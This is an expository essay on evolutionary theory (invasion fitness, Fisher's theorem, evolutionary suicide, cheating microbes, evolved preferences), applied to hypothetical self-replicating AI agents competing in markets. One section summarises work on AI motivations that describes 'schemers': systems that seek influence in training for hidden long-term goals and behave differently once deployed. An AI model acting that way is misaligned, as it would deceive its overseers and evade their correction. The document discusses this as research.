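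*Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties* (Rohr and Loeuille, 2022) sorts similar models by what the trait affects. If the trait affects only a type's growth rate in an empty environment, selection maximizes both that rate and the size of the settled population. If it also affects how strongly crowding holds individuals back, but in a way that depends only on their own trait, selection still maximizes population size but generally not the growth rate. If competition depends on the traits of both competitors, as it does for agents that prefer different jobs, selection generally maximizes neither, and branching becomes possible.

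### Splitting that continues

The two branches stop moving apart at about 0.99 and −0.99. Each is again at a fitness minimum, so each can split. A type at 0 can also return, growing at about 0.05r, because competition in the middle fell as the branches moved apart. In this model an agent's growth depends on the number of competitors at each position along the scale, so the environmental dimension does not limit the number of types to a few.

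In *Modes of competition and the fitness of evolved populations*, Rogers and McKane (2014) simulated individuals with trait values on a ring, where no position was inherently better than any other. The individuals competed by consuming a common resource, and the strength of competition between any two depended on how much their resource use overlapped. The standard theory predicts that such a population will keep splitting until it fills the ring evenly.

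The simulated populations instead formed a small number of separate clusters. One run produced five, at least two of which were near fitness minima. At every mutation rate that Rogers and McKane tried, individuals were on average closer to a fitness minimum than to a maximum. In simulations where individuals attacked each other directly, and only if their traits were similar enough, the clusters settled at fitness maxima, as the theory predicts.

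Rogers and McKane attribute the difference to the randomness of births and deaths in a finite population, which the standard theory leaves out. Their model is deliberately simple, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that types that last must be better than their close alternatives.

### Digital organisms and bacteria

Avida, a successor to Tierra, lets researchers directly test the link between resources and coexistence. Its organisms are self-copying programs that gain extra processor time by performing logical operations. In 2004, Stephanie Chow and colleagues reported in *Science* on populations of fixed size with nine resources, each tied to a different operation. A program gained less time from an operation when other programs had already used up its resource.

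The most species coexisted when resources flowed in at an intermediate rate. At very low rates, the resources added too little processor time to support specialists. At very high rates, the programs could not use the resources up, so a common way of gaining processor time still yielded as much as a rare one. All the programs lived in the same well-mixed environment, so neither separate habitats nor changing conditions could explain the diversity. The number of resources was also the same throughout, but the inflow rate determined whether the programs could deplete them, and only a quantity that competitors affect counts towards the environmental dimension.

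Bacteria can create additional resources themselves. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where glucose is the limiting nutrient. The bacteria go through about 6.6 generations between transfers.

In 2000, Daniel Rozen and Lenski described two lineages that had coexisted in one of these populations for more than 10,000 generations. The L type, named for its large colonies, grew about 20% faster on fresh glucose, the only sugar the experimenters supplied. The S type, which forms small colonies, grew better on L's waste, which had become a second resource, and survived better after the glucose ran out. Each type increased when it was rare.

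Coexistence also evolved in other populations in the experiment. In 2017, Benjamin Good and colleagues published genetic data from all twelve populations over 60,000 generations. In at least nine of them, two lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations. This is strong evidence that coexistence can evolve in a simple environment, though conditions in the flasks alternate daily between plenty and starvation, which gives types another way to specialize.

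Over the same experiment, evolved bacteria kept getting better at competing directly with their ancestor. So a single score can predict the winner between types thousands of generations apart, but not whether one current lineage will displace another.

### Strains that take over infected hosts

Diseases provide a well-studied case in which one added interaction stops selection from maximizing R0. Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of Virulence*, starts with a model in which uninfected hosts arrive at rate k and die at rate u. A strain has infectivity β and virulence v, the extra death rate that it causes in infected hosts. Its R0 in an uninfected population is

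R0 = βk/(u(u + v)).

If an infected host can't catch another strain, two strains can coexist only if their R0 values are exactly equal. Otherwise the strain with the higher R0 displaces the other.

Nowak and Robert May had shown in 1994 that this result depends on infected hosts being safe from other strains. Under *superinfection*, a more virulent strain can take over a host that already carries a milder one, at a rate σ relative to the infection of uninfected hosts. With Nowak's values of k = 1, u = 1 and β = 8v/(1 + v), a mild strain with v = 1 has an R0 of 2, the highest possible, and a virulent strain with v = 2 has an R0 of 1.78. Their invasion fitnesses are as follows.

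| Takeover rate σ | Virulent newcomer among mild residents | Mild newcomer among virulent residents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | +0.25 | mild strain wins |
| 0.3 | +0.07 | +0.02 | both persist |
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.53 | virulent strain wins |

Each strain's R0 is the same in every row because R0 describes a population with no infected hosts to take over. When the mild strain is resident, the uninfected hosts number half the original population and the infected hosts a quarter of it. The virulent strain can't persist on the uninfected hosts alone, but if σ is large enough, it can persist by also taking over infected ones.

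Nowak also simulated many strains at once, with virulence drawn at random between 0 and 5. The strain with the highest R0 won when there was no superinfection, but with superinfection a group of strains coexisted, all of them more virulent than that one. If σ is above 1, a strain can persist with an R0 below 1, because milder strains supply it with infected hosts. With three or more strains, the population may also cycle, so that one level of virulence dominates for a long time before another suddenly takes over.

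Lion and Metz trace the failure to environmental dimension. A new strain can take over hosts that the resident strain has infected, but the resident can also take over hosts that the new strain has infected. This benefit and risk depend differently on each strain's ability to take over a host, so the number of uninfected hosts is no longer enough to describe the environment.

They argue that almost every realistic addition to the basic model has a similar effect. Their examples include death rates that rise with the number of hosts, more than one route of transmission, and infection that spreads mainly between neighbours. In another, recovery from one strain gives only partial immunity to others. Selection then brings virulence to the level that maximizes R0, but the population may split there into a more virulent and a less virulent strain. Data from before the split would seem to confirm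 that selection maximizes R0.

Superinfection doesn't always lead to coexistence. Boldin, Geritz and Kisdi (2009) found that in models with a constant host population or logistic growth, strains near some singular points exclude each other, which prevents branching there.

AI agents could face the same kind of competition if some were good at winning customers who had no agent yet, and others were good at replacing agents that customers already used. Counting the customers each agent gains in an empty market would measure only the first ability.

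### When a fixed score is a good approximation

Frequency dependence might exist almost everywhere and still be too weak to matter much. Metz and Geritz examine this possibility. With an exact score ψ, invasion fitness has the form

s_X(Y) = f(Y, X)(ψ(Y) − ψ(X)),

where f is always positive. They call frequency dependence *weak* if the true invasion fitness is close to some function of this form in its values, slopes and curvatures.

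If the deviation is small enough, selection moves the population in nearly the direction that raises ψ fastest. Evolution by small steps ends close to a peak of ψ, and types there resist nearby newcomers. A small proportion of possible pairs of types can still coexist, but later newcomers eventually restore a single type. These results require ψ to have a finite number of peaks and other level points, all at different heights, and to curve clearly at each.

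The example of agents that prefer different jobs illustrates what "small enough" means. If all types competed equally, a would be 1 everywhere and invasion fitness would be r(K(y) − K(x))/K(y), which has the required form with K as the exact score. If a instead has a width of 10, types compete almost equally, and an agent at 1 can coexist only with types between about −1.08 and −0.92, whose K is nearly the same as its own. With the original width of 1, it could coexist with any type below 0.6 or above 1.67. At a width of 10, a newcomer at 0 invades the pair at 1 and −1 at a rate of 0.11r, and neither of them can return once the newcomer is resident.

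The curvature matters because types near a peak have almost equal scores, so even a slight benefit from being different can determine which of them spreads. If a keeps its width of 10 but K has a width of 20, the top of K is so flat that the population splits there. The approximation works when the benefit of being different is small compared with what a type loses by moving away from the peak. This condition is plausible for AI agents that all do the same standard task, but less so where agents can specialize, use each other's output or take over each other's customers.

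Biologists often make accurate predictions by maximizing some measure of success. Gyllenberg and colleagues offer an explanation that holds however strong frequency dependence is. An ESS has the highest growth rate in the environment it creates, so a biologist who measures that environment and calculates the best type for it will often find the type that already lives there. The calculation takes the environment as given, so it doesn't predict what selection will do after a change such as a new fishing policy.

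The myxoma virus, which people released in Australia to control rabbits, has served as evidence that selection maximizes R0. Its virulence soon settled near the level with the highest estimated R0. Lion and Metz accept that R0 was a reasonable guide in those early years, when more virulent strains spread more readily but killed their hosts sooner. The rabbits then evolved resistance, so the virus faced more than one kind of host, and selection began to favour higher virulence again.

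## When selection lowers average growth or ends a population

Invasion fitness determines which types can spread, but not whether the population is better off afterward. Claim (a) is that the population is better off, because selection raises its average growth. The usual support is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, which links the rise in mean fitness to genetic variance. For types that copy themselves exactly, a short calculation shows where the variance comes from and what the theorem omits.

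### The calculation for exact copies

Suppose a population contains types A and B, which grow at rates W_A and W_B, and A's share is p. Average growth is then

W̄ = pW_A + (1 − p)W_B.

By the replicator equation, A's share changes at a rate of p(1 − p)(W_A − W_B). The average changes because the shares shift and because each type's own growth rate may change along the way. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, combine the two effects as follows:

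dW̄/dt = p(1 − p)(W_A − W_B)² + [p dW_A/dt + (1 − p) dW_B/dt].

The expression before the bracket (the *variance term*) is the variance in growth rates, which is never negative. The bracket (the *feedback term*) is the average change in each type's growth rate as conditions change, and it can be positive or negative.

If each type's growth rate is fixed, the feedback term is zero and the average rises until only the faster type is left. When generations are separate, as with the agents that make two or three copies and then shut down, the average rises each generation by the variance divided by the mean. With equal numbers of both types, this is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, so the average rises from 2.5 copies to 2.6 as the three-copy type's share grows from 50% to 60%. Claim (a) is therefore correct for agents that are spreading through an empty market and don't yet affect prices or each other.

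### Defectors that lower the average

Now suppose agents work in randomly matched pairs, and an agent's growth rate equals its monthly earnings. Two cooperators earn 3 each. When a defector is paired with a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Two defectors earn 1 each. If defectors make up a share d of the population, a cooperator earns 3 − 3d on average and a defector earns 5 − 4d. The defector's advantage is 2 − d, which is at least 1 in every mix, so selection always favours defectors. But the population's average growth rate is 3 − d − d², which falls from 3 to 1 as d rises from 0 to 1.

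| Share of defectors | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Average | Variance term | Feedback term | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 | +0.32 | −0.53 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | +0.56 | −1.31 | −0.75 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 | +0.11 | −0.39 | −0.28 |

The variance term is positive in every row because defectors earn more than cooperators. The feedback term is negative because each additional defector lowers the earnings of the agents it meets, including other defectors. It outweighs the variance term in every row, and is one and a half times as large when defectors are rare and four times as large when nearly all agents are defectors.

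Average growth can also rise and then fall. Svensson and Connallon give a model in which one type has constant fitness and the other does worse as it becomes more common. Agents that research their own trades and agents that imitate them fit this model if each researcher always leaves 1.1 copies a month, while an imitator's output falls linearly from 1.4 copies when imitators are 10% of the population to 0.9 when they are 90%. The average is 1.1 with researchers alone and rises to about 1.15 when imitators reach 29%. Imitators still leave more copies than researchers at that point, so they keep spreading until they reach 58%, where both types leave 1.1 copies and the average is back to 1.1.

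In sexual species, average fitness can fall even if each combination of genes has a constant fitness. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, cites a 1964 model by the statistician P. A. P. Moran in which two genes interact. Parents with a successful combination pass on only parts of it, and those parts may do badly in the offspring. Copying AI agents exactly avoids this problem, though developers might recreate it by merging parts of different models.

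### Two readings of Fisher's theorem

Early readers, including the geneticist Sewall Wright, took Fisher's theorem to describe the total change in mean fitness. The defectors would be a counterexample if the theorem meant that. Fisher had constructed a counterexample himself, so he probably meant something else.

In 1972 George Price proposed that the theorem concerns only part of the change in average fitness. In a sexual species, this part is the change that would follow from shifts in gene frequencies if each gene variant kept its present average effect on fitness. For exact copies, it is the change that would follow from shifts in the types' shares if each type kept its current growth rate. This partial change equals the variance term, so on this reading the theorem is exactly true, even for the defectors. When defectors make up half the population, the partial change is +0.56 a month,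 while the actual average falls at 0.75 a month.

Fisher attributed the remainder to a "deterioration" of the environment. Dieckmann and Ferrière argue that he seems to have meant undirected changes, such as mutations or a shift in climate, but that the main cause is usually change in the population's own composition.

Birch argues that the partial change does not measure the direction in which selection pushes. If it did, it would still support a version of claim (a). Selection makes defectors more common, which lowers everyone's earnings. That fall in earnings is therefore also an effect of selection, so a measure that leaves it out can't capture selection's whole contribution.

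According to Birch, the biologists Steven Frank and Alan Grafen see no problem in equating the partial change with the effect of selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha defends the idea more cautiously, suggesting that the partial change is the effect of selection *acting in a constant environment*. This requires defining the environment very broadly, to include the mix of competitors and even the other genes in the same body. Okasha replies that this definition is natural from the viewpoint of a single gene, which was Fisher's viewpoint. Similarly, we can say that gravity pulls a balloon down even while the surrounding air lifts it.

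Birch objects that selection cannot act in an environment that is constant in this sense, because it changes the mix of types whenever it acts. (For the balloon analogy to match, gravity's pull would have to make the air rise.) The defence then implies only that mean fitness rises when selection has no effect on any type's growth rate, which biologists already knew. He calls the principle "vacuous" wherever such effects matter, though he accepts that the theorem is sound and may be useful in other ways. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether particular traits meet those conditions.

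This dispute is mainly about how to divide a change among its causes, since both sides agree on the total. A forecast of how many agents will be running, or what they will earn, needs that total, and neither reading of the theorem guarantees that it will be positive.

### Fewer agents and less output

Average growth is zero in a settled population whichever type has won, so a lasting decline has to be measured another way. Svensson and Connallon suggest using population size. Suppose crowding raises each agent's removal rate by 1 a month for every 1,000 agents in the population. Cooperators then settle at 3,000 agents, where removals cancel their growth rate of 3, and defectors settle at 1,000. Defectors outcompete cooperators in every mix, but their takeover cuts the population by two-thirds and its total earnings from 9,000 a month to 1,000.

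Selection can also increase the size of a population, depending on how newcomers affect the agents already there. In a model that Svensson and Connallon discuss, two types compete less with each other than with their own kind. If each type would reach 1,000 agents on its own, and competition between the types is half as strong as competition within them, the two together reach about 1,330. If they use entirely different resources, they reach 2,000.

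A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, but it has to put energy into wood instead of seeds. Once all the trees are tall, none has gained any light, and all have less energy for seeds. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, call this a "component" tragedy, in which selfish competition reduces what the group produces but the group persists. They contrast it with a "collapsing" tragedy, in which the shared resource disappears completely and the population may die out as a result.

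A fixed cost can turn the first kind of tragedy into the second. Suppose each of the paired agents must pay 2 a month to stay on its server. Cooperators paired with each other have 1 left over, and a population of them settles at 1,000 agents. A defector paired with a cooperator has 3 left over, so defectors spread. Once they exceed about 62% of the population, average earnings fall below 2 and the population shrinks even without crowding. Defectors do better than cooperators throughout the decline, so cooperators cannot recover, and eventually no agents are left.

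### Evolutionary suicide

In that example, one large change in behaviour destroys the population, but a series of small changes can do the same. Dieckmann and Ferrière use the term *evolutionary suicide* for a sequence of successful invasions that takes a population's traits across a boundary beyond which the population can't persist. A newcomer from beyond the boundary can't survive alone, but it can invade while the residents keep conditions tolerable.

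They describe a model by Gyllenberg and Parvinen in which competing animals evolve larger bodies. A simplified version can represent a marketplace. Suppose buyers prefer a marketplace with many agents, so that N thousand agents attract a fraction N/(1 + N) of all possible buyers. This is an Allee effect. Agents also differ in how much effort they put into taking customers from rivals. Effort protects an agent from competition but leaves it less to spend on copies. For small differences in effort, an agent with effort y among residents with effort x grows at

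s_x(y) = (6 − y)N/(1 + N) − 1 − (1 + x − y)N.

The three parts are copying, a constant shutdown rate and losses to rivals. Because of the Allee effect, each resident type settles at one population size but dies out if it falls below a smaller one.

| Resident's effort | Settled population | Dies out below | Growth of newcomer with 0.1 more effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,730 | 270 | +0.29 |
| 1.00 | 2,620 | 380 | +0.19 |
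| 1.50 | 2,000 | 500 | +0.13 |
| 1.95 | 1,250 | 800 | +0.07 |
| 2.05 | none | any size | none |

Selection always favors more effort, so the population moves down the table. The two sizes get closer as effort rises and meet at 1,000 agents when effort reaches 2. At any higher effort, an agent population shrinks whatever its size. But an agent with an effort of 2.05 can invade residents at 1.95, because the 1,250 residents attract enough buyers for its type to grow. The new type continues to do better than the residents as their combined numbers fall. Once it makes up more than half of the population, average effort exceeds 2 and extinction is certain.

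Shortly before the collapse, the marketplace has 1,250 agents, a third of the original number. An observer who extrapolated from the earlier decline would expect the marketplace to shrink further but still have some agents left.

Dieckmann and Ferrière distinguish evolutionary suicide from two milder outcomes. In *evolutionary deterioration*, the population declines gradually and chance events may then drive it extinct. In *evolutionary collapse*, the population drops suddenly to a lower level where it can persist, but with a much higher risk of accidental extinction. They also point out that even when an optimization principle exists, selection need not maximize a population's ability to survive.

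### Why gradual decline is usually not enough

Suppose all possible buyers visit the marketplace however few agents it has. Residents with effort x then settle at 5 − x thousand agents, so the population would shrink smoothly to zero if effort rose to 5. But selection raises effort only from 0 to 4, which reduces the population from 5,000 to 1,000. An extra unit of effort lowers an agent's copying by 1 and its losses to rivals by N, the population in thousands. Below 1,000 agents, N is less than 1, so extra effort would reduce copying more than it reduced losses.

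Dieckmann and Ferrière give a general version of this argument. When numbers approach zero smoothly, the few remaining individuals barely affect one another, so competing harder gains them little. Selection then favors the types that grow best in a nearly empty environment. Types further from the boundary grow better there, so selection close to the boundary leads away from it.

In the marketplace with the Allee effect, the number of agents drops abruptly from about 1,000 to zero at the boundary. The agents are still competing for customers up to that point, so selection continues to favour more effort. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, set out the conditions at the boundary that determine whether suicide occurs. Roughly, the population must disappear abruptly at some trait value, and selection just before that value must still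 favour movement towards it. They also showed that suicide doesn't require differences in age, size or location between individuals.

The requirement that the population disappear abruptly depends on competition fading as individuals become scarce, which may not happen if agents work in pairs. Suppose an agent that contributes y to a joint job, with a partner that contributes x, grows at 3x − y − 1 − N, where N is the population in thousands. Residents settle at N = 2x − 1, which falls smoothly to zero as x falls to 0.5. But an agent that contributes less than its partner always grows faster than the residents, because even the last few agents have partners to exploit. Selection therefore drives the population to extinction. Boldin and Kisdi reported a related exception in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, for diseases whose spread depends on the fraction of hosts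 that are infected rather than on their number.

Evolutionary suicide also occurs in models of more familiar situations. In one, a species lives in many separate patches and needs migrants to resettle the patches that empty. If travel is dangerous enough, selection favours individuals that stay at home, and eventually too few migrate to sustain the species. In another, a fishery removes the same weight of fish every year. Selection favours fish that mature younger and smaller, until the stock suddenly dies out.

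### Cheating bacteria

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* offers a laboratory test. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a fruiting body, where a small minority become hardy spores and most of the others die. This process depends on chemical signals between cells. Some strains make too little of the signals and produce few or no spores alone, but when mixed with cooperative strains, they use those strains' signals and turn a larger proportion of their own cells into spores.

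Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer tested three such cheaters in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (2003). According to *MyxoEE-2*, the Velicer laboratory's account of the experiment, each cheater started at 1% of a population, and cooperators made up the rest. The populations went through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation.

Fiegna and Velicer observed four kinds of outcome:

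- cheaters became common and persisted with little effect on total numbers;
- cheaters persisted after the population had crashed;
- cheaters died out in a crash and cooperators survived;
- the whole population died out.

In all these cases, the cheaters had an advantage when rare, so the experimenters couldn't predict the outcome from that advantage alone. A crash can eliminate the cheaters because they depend on cooperators to make spores. When cheaters are too common, few cells of either type survive starvation, and the survivors may all be cooperators.

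Rankin and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which cheaters drove a population extinct. That was one outcome, but coexistence and recovery were also possible. In one population, a cheater mutated into a new cooperator, which the laboratory named Phoenix. Phoenix displaced the original cooperator, and its cheating parent strain could not exploit it.

*Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, 2024) notes that later experiments have repeated the crashes and some of the extinctions. Its own experiments showed that the advantage of cheating depends on past conditions. Cheaters generally had a smaller advantage, or none, if they, the cooperators or both had grown on scarce nutrients before they met. Each strain on its own made as many spores after scarcity as after plenty, so testing the strains separately would have missed the effect.

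These bacteria show that, in the laboratory, selection within a population can destroy it. It is much less clear how often this happens in nature, partly because the populations available to biologists are the ones that survived. Rankin and colleagues call this a central open question, and note that a resource that has already collapsed is hard to study.

A population can also become more fragile without shrinking. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) studied yeast in which cooperators release an enzyme that breaks down sugar for the whole group. Cheaters, which don't make the enzyme, did not significantly change the density at which the population settled, but they made it less able to recover from disturbances and to adapt when conditions deteriorated quickly. If AI agents rely on each other's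 work, a steady number of running agents would therefore be poor evidence that competition was harmless.

### What can prevent collapse

Agents that mostly interact with their own type bear more of the consequences of their behaviour. Suppose each agent is paired with its own type in a fraction k of jobs, and with a random partner in the rest. A rare defector among cooperators then earns 5 − 4k instead of 5. If k is above one half, this is less than the 3 that cooperators earn, so defectors cannot invade. If k is 0.4, defectors settle at two thirds of the population and everyone earns 1.8. That is more than the 1 they would each earn if all defected, but the population still dies out if each agent must pay 2 for its server.

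Spatial structure can have this effect because offspring often live near their parents and so meet relatives more often than strangers. Rankin and colleagues add that restraint evolves most readily when individuals interact with relatives but compete for resources with the whole population. If individuals compete only within their own group, cooperation benefits their closest rivals.

Punishment can work in a well-mixed population. A fine of more than 2 a month would cancel the defectors' advantage in every mix, though it would have to be higher if some defectors escaped detection. In nature, punishment often has a free-rider problem, because punishing lowers an individual's fitness and those that leave it to others avoid that loss. A platform that charges for access and collects the fines itself might avoid this problem. Punishment can also evolve. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes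 an experiment in which long exposure to cheaters produced a strain of *Myxococcus* that suppresses them, probably with a chemical.

Selfishness sometimes limits itself, as when an animal defends an ever larger territory and eventually cannot use all the food in it, so the benefit of further fighting falls. In the marketplace with the Allee effect, extra effort always brought some further benefit, which was one reason the population collapsed.

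Competition between groups can remove populations that waste too much on internal conflict. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues, in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, modelled two species that share most of their food, only one of which evolves to fight among its own members. Living alone, this species evolves to spend about 9% of its effort on fighting, and its numbers fall by about the same proportion. With the peaceful species present, it goes extinct before its fighting reaches that level.

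The same researchers simulated many species that differed in how much their members stood to gain from selfishness. When species evolved in isolation, extinctions roughly halved the median potential gain among the survivors. When species also competed with each other, the median roughly halved again. It fell because species with the strongest incentives for conflict disappeared more often, not because individuals became more restrained for the good of their species.

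This process could operate among AI agents if companies or marketplaces competed for customers, and customers left those whose agents spent their resources fighting each other. But it protects the wider system only by letting individual populations fail. If one marketplace served nearly everyone, it would have no competitor to limit its agents' infighting or to replace it after a collapse.

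## Whether selection favours agents that aim at replication

The agents in the examples so far have differed in price, speed, effort and honesty, and their goals have made no difference. Claim (c) holds that the surviving agents will have a *replication-maximizing goal*, the aim of producing as many copies or descendants as possible.

### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Suppose three types of AI agent sell the same service. The first aims to make as many copies of itself as possible. The second aims to translate every book ever written, and runs more copies of itself because they translate more books. The third has no long-term aim, but habitually takes any job that pays more than it costs and spends the profit on new copies. If all three take the same jobs and spend their profits in the same way, they grow at the same rate. Each then has an invasion fitness of zero among the others,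 so only chance changes their shares of the population.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies this reasoning to AI training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some of a system's actions, and training strengthens the internal patterns that produced them. The essay treats a motive as fit if the actions it leads to increase its own later influence on the system. Three families of motives can then be about equally fit:

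- *fitness-seekers* aim at that influence, or at a close cause of it such as reward;
- *schemers* want something that the influence would help them get, such as more paperclips in the long run;
- *kludges* are collections of narrower motives and habits that together produce the same actions.

Only fitness-seekers resemble the agents in claim (c). The essay notes that there are far more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to seek influence. But the number of possible goals is weak evidence of which will appear unless training is about equally likely to produce each.

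Goals start to matter when circumstances change. If a platform offered to run unlimited copies that did no work, the first type of agent would accept. The second would decline, since idle copies translate nothing, and the third would ignore the offer because it isn't a job. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up essay, argues more generally that agents that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in use, depending on their motives.

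The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides drew a similar distinction for animals and people. They argued that organisms act on evolved habits, tastes and drives that led to reproduction in the past, rather than pursuing reproduction itself. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors choose ripe fruit, but it can damage the health of people who shop in supermarkets. People also use contraception, which someone trying to maximize their descendants would rarely do. Natural selection has therefore produced one species of capable planners, most of whom don't aim to maximize replication.

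### Behaving as if maximizing fitness

A weaker claim is that evolved individuals behave *as if* they were trying to maximize their fitness, whether or not they actually have that goal. Behavioural ecologists often assume this when they predict what an animal will do. The biologist Alan Grafen tried to justify the assumption mathematically in his Formal Darwinism project, which Birch examines in detail.

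Grafen connects two kinds of mathematics. One describes how selection changes the frequencies of genes. The other, which economists use for rational choice, describes an individual that picks the best option from a set. Two concepts link them. There is *scope for selection* if selection would change the average of some heritable quantity, real or hypothetical. There is *potential for positive selection* if selection would favour some feasible trait were it present. Grafen proved four statements:

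1. If every individual acts optimally, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If all individuals fall short of the optimum by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
3. If some individuals do better than others, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes according to how closely the gene goes with success.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual acts optimally.

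If all agents check their work once before delivery, for example, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential, because agents that checked twice would spread. If all agents check twice, there is neither. An observer could then describe every agent as choosing the best number of checks, even if none of them ever considered how many to make.

Birch argues that these links don't establish that populations settle when, and only when, individuals act optimally. His first counterexample is sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, people with two copies have the disease, and people with none lack the resistance. The population can settle at a stable frequency of the gene even though many people do worse than those with one copy. In his second counterexample, all individuals start with one copy of each of two gene variants, which is the best combination.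 There is neither scope nor potential, yet sexual reproduction breaks up the combination, and about half of the next generation lacks it.

The philosophers Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte raised a related problem with "scope for selection". Grafen allows hypothetical heritable quantities, so whenever fitness varies, at least one such quantity must correlate with it, even if no actual gene does. There can therefore be scope for selection while every gene frequency stays the same.

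Like the problem in Moran's model of interacting genes, most of these difficulties disappear with exact copying, so they matter less for AI agents. Grafen's assumption that there is no frequency dependence is harder to satisfy. His proofs need it because an individual has no fixed best option if its success depends on what others do. Andy Gardner and John Welch proposed treating the current mix of types as part of the environment. An individual can then act optimally given the mix, but the optimum may change as the mix does. In a population of defectors, for instance, each agent is doing the best it can, although all would do better as cooperators.

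### What evolved agents appear to maximize

Whether agents at an ESS look as if they are maximizing something, and what that is, depends partly on who their neighbours are. In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) studied a population divided into many small groups. Some offspring stay in the group where they were born and others migrate, so neighbours are often relatives. They asked whether the strategies that no newcomer can invade are the same ones individuals would choose if each freely pursued some personal goal.

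If all offspring migrate, the uninvadable strategies are those in which each individual maximizes its own fitness, given what the others do. If some offspring stay at home, no simple goal works in every case. One candidate is a common textbook version of *inclusive fitness*, which adds the fitness of an individual's neighbours, weighted by relatedness, to its own. In an example with groups of two and little migration, one strategy resists every newcomer, but an individual maximizing this sum would abandon it. With different numbers, individuals maximizing the sum would settle on a strategy that newcomers could invade.

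The mismatch arises because selection acts on a lineage over many generations. How often members of a lineage meet depends on how well the lineage has done, so selection affects how much weight an individual should place on relatives. An individual's goal with fixed weights can't capture this in general.

Lehmann and colleagues did find a goal that works when selection is weak, meaning that differences in behaviour change survival or reproduction only slightly. The result holds however complicated the interaction is, as long as the evolving traits don't affect migration. Individuals then behave as if they cared about their own payoff, the payoff they would get if their neighbours acted as they do, and how far their payoff exceeds their neighbours'.

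For example, suppose the two agents in each group produce quantities q₁ and q₂ of a service that costs nothing to supply, and the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. In a version of the model where one adult in each group dies at a time and half of all offspring migrate, the formulas give the three concerns weights in the ratio 6:3:1. Each agent then produces 0.3125 and earns 0.117. If all offspring migrated, only the first concern would remain, and each agent would produce 1/3 and earn 0.111.

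An observer could describe these agents' behaviour with the three weights, but the agents need not have them as goals, since different goals can produce the same behaviour, as Lehmann and colleagues point out. They also note that the interpretation assumes individuals can adopt any strategy, whereas real animals often follow simple rules that limit how well they can respond. An agent with a few fixed rules might likewise be unable to act in line with the weights.

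### When goals themselves evolve

Economists have studied goals more directly, using models in which goals are the heritable traits. An agent's goal determines how it behaves. Its behaviour and its rival's together determine its actual payoff, and that payoff determines how many copies it leaves, whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

Suppose agents in the same market are instead paired at random from a large population and copied in proportion to their earnings. A *payoff-maximizer* tries to earn as much as possible in each pairing. Because earnings determine its number of copies, it acts within each pairing as a replication-maximizer would.

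If its rival produces q₂, a payoff-maximizer earns most by producing (1 − q₂)/2. When two payoff-maximizers meet, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9. A newcomer that acts as though it received a bonus of 1/4 for each unit it produces, perhaps because it values market share, prefers to produce (1.25 − q₂)/2. A payoff-maximizer that knows this produces less, and the two settle at 1/2 for the newcomer and 1/4 for its rival. The price falls to 1/4, so the newcomer actually earns 1/8 and its rival 1/16.

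A rare newcomer meets almost only payoff-maximizers and so earns 1/8 on average, while payoff-maximizers mostly meet each other and earn 1/9. The newcomer therefore leaves 12.5% more copies and spreads. The payoff-maximizers lose ground because they keep choosing the output that earns them the most at the time. Against the newcomer's output of 1/2, they would earn even less by sticking to 1/3.

The table shows what each newcomer earns among each kind of resident.

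| Newcomer's bonus | Residents: no bonus | Residents: q/4 | Residents: q/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| q/4 | 0.125 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| q/5 | 0.124 | 0.070 | 0.080 |

Once agents with a bonus of q/4 have taken over, payoff-maximizers can't return. But agents with a slightly smaller bonus do a little better, and the population eventually settles at q/5, which no other bonus can invade. Selection has then lowered average earnings, as it did with the defectors: each agent earns 0.08, 28% less than when all were payoff-maximizers.

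Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, analysed a more general version of this market and interpreted the bonus as overconfidence. Agents that overestimate what buyers will pay produce more, and their rivals respond in a way that benefits the overconfident agents. Overconfidence is also an advantage when the agents' activities help each other, because an overconfident agent's extra effort encourages its partner to do more. Heifetz and colleagues proved that under a wide range of selection processes the population converges on a single level of overconfidence, which is above zero whenever the agents affect each other. Their proof covers products that are not perfect substitutes, and for identical products their formula gives the bonus of q/5 found above.

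The idea applies far beyond this market. *What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2004) proved that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some amount of distortion raises the player's actual payoff. A population therefore doesn't converge on payoff-maximizers. The distortion could be altruism, spite, overconfidence or concern for status, and which direction helps depends on the game.

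The proof separates two effects of a slight distortion. First, the player moves away from its best action, but a small move near a maximum barely lowers its payoff. Second, the rival changes its action, which can matter much more. In the market, suppose a newcomer has a bonus of only q/100. If its rival kept producing 1/3, the newcomer would earn about 0.02% less. But the rival cuts its output to 0.33, so the newcomer earns about 1% more.

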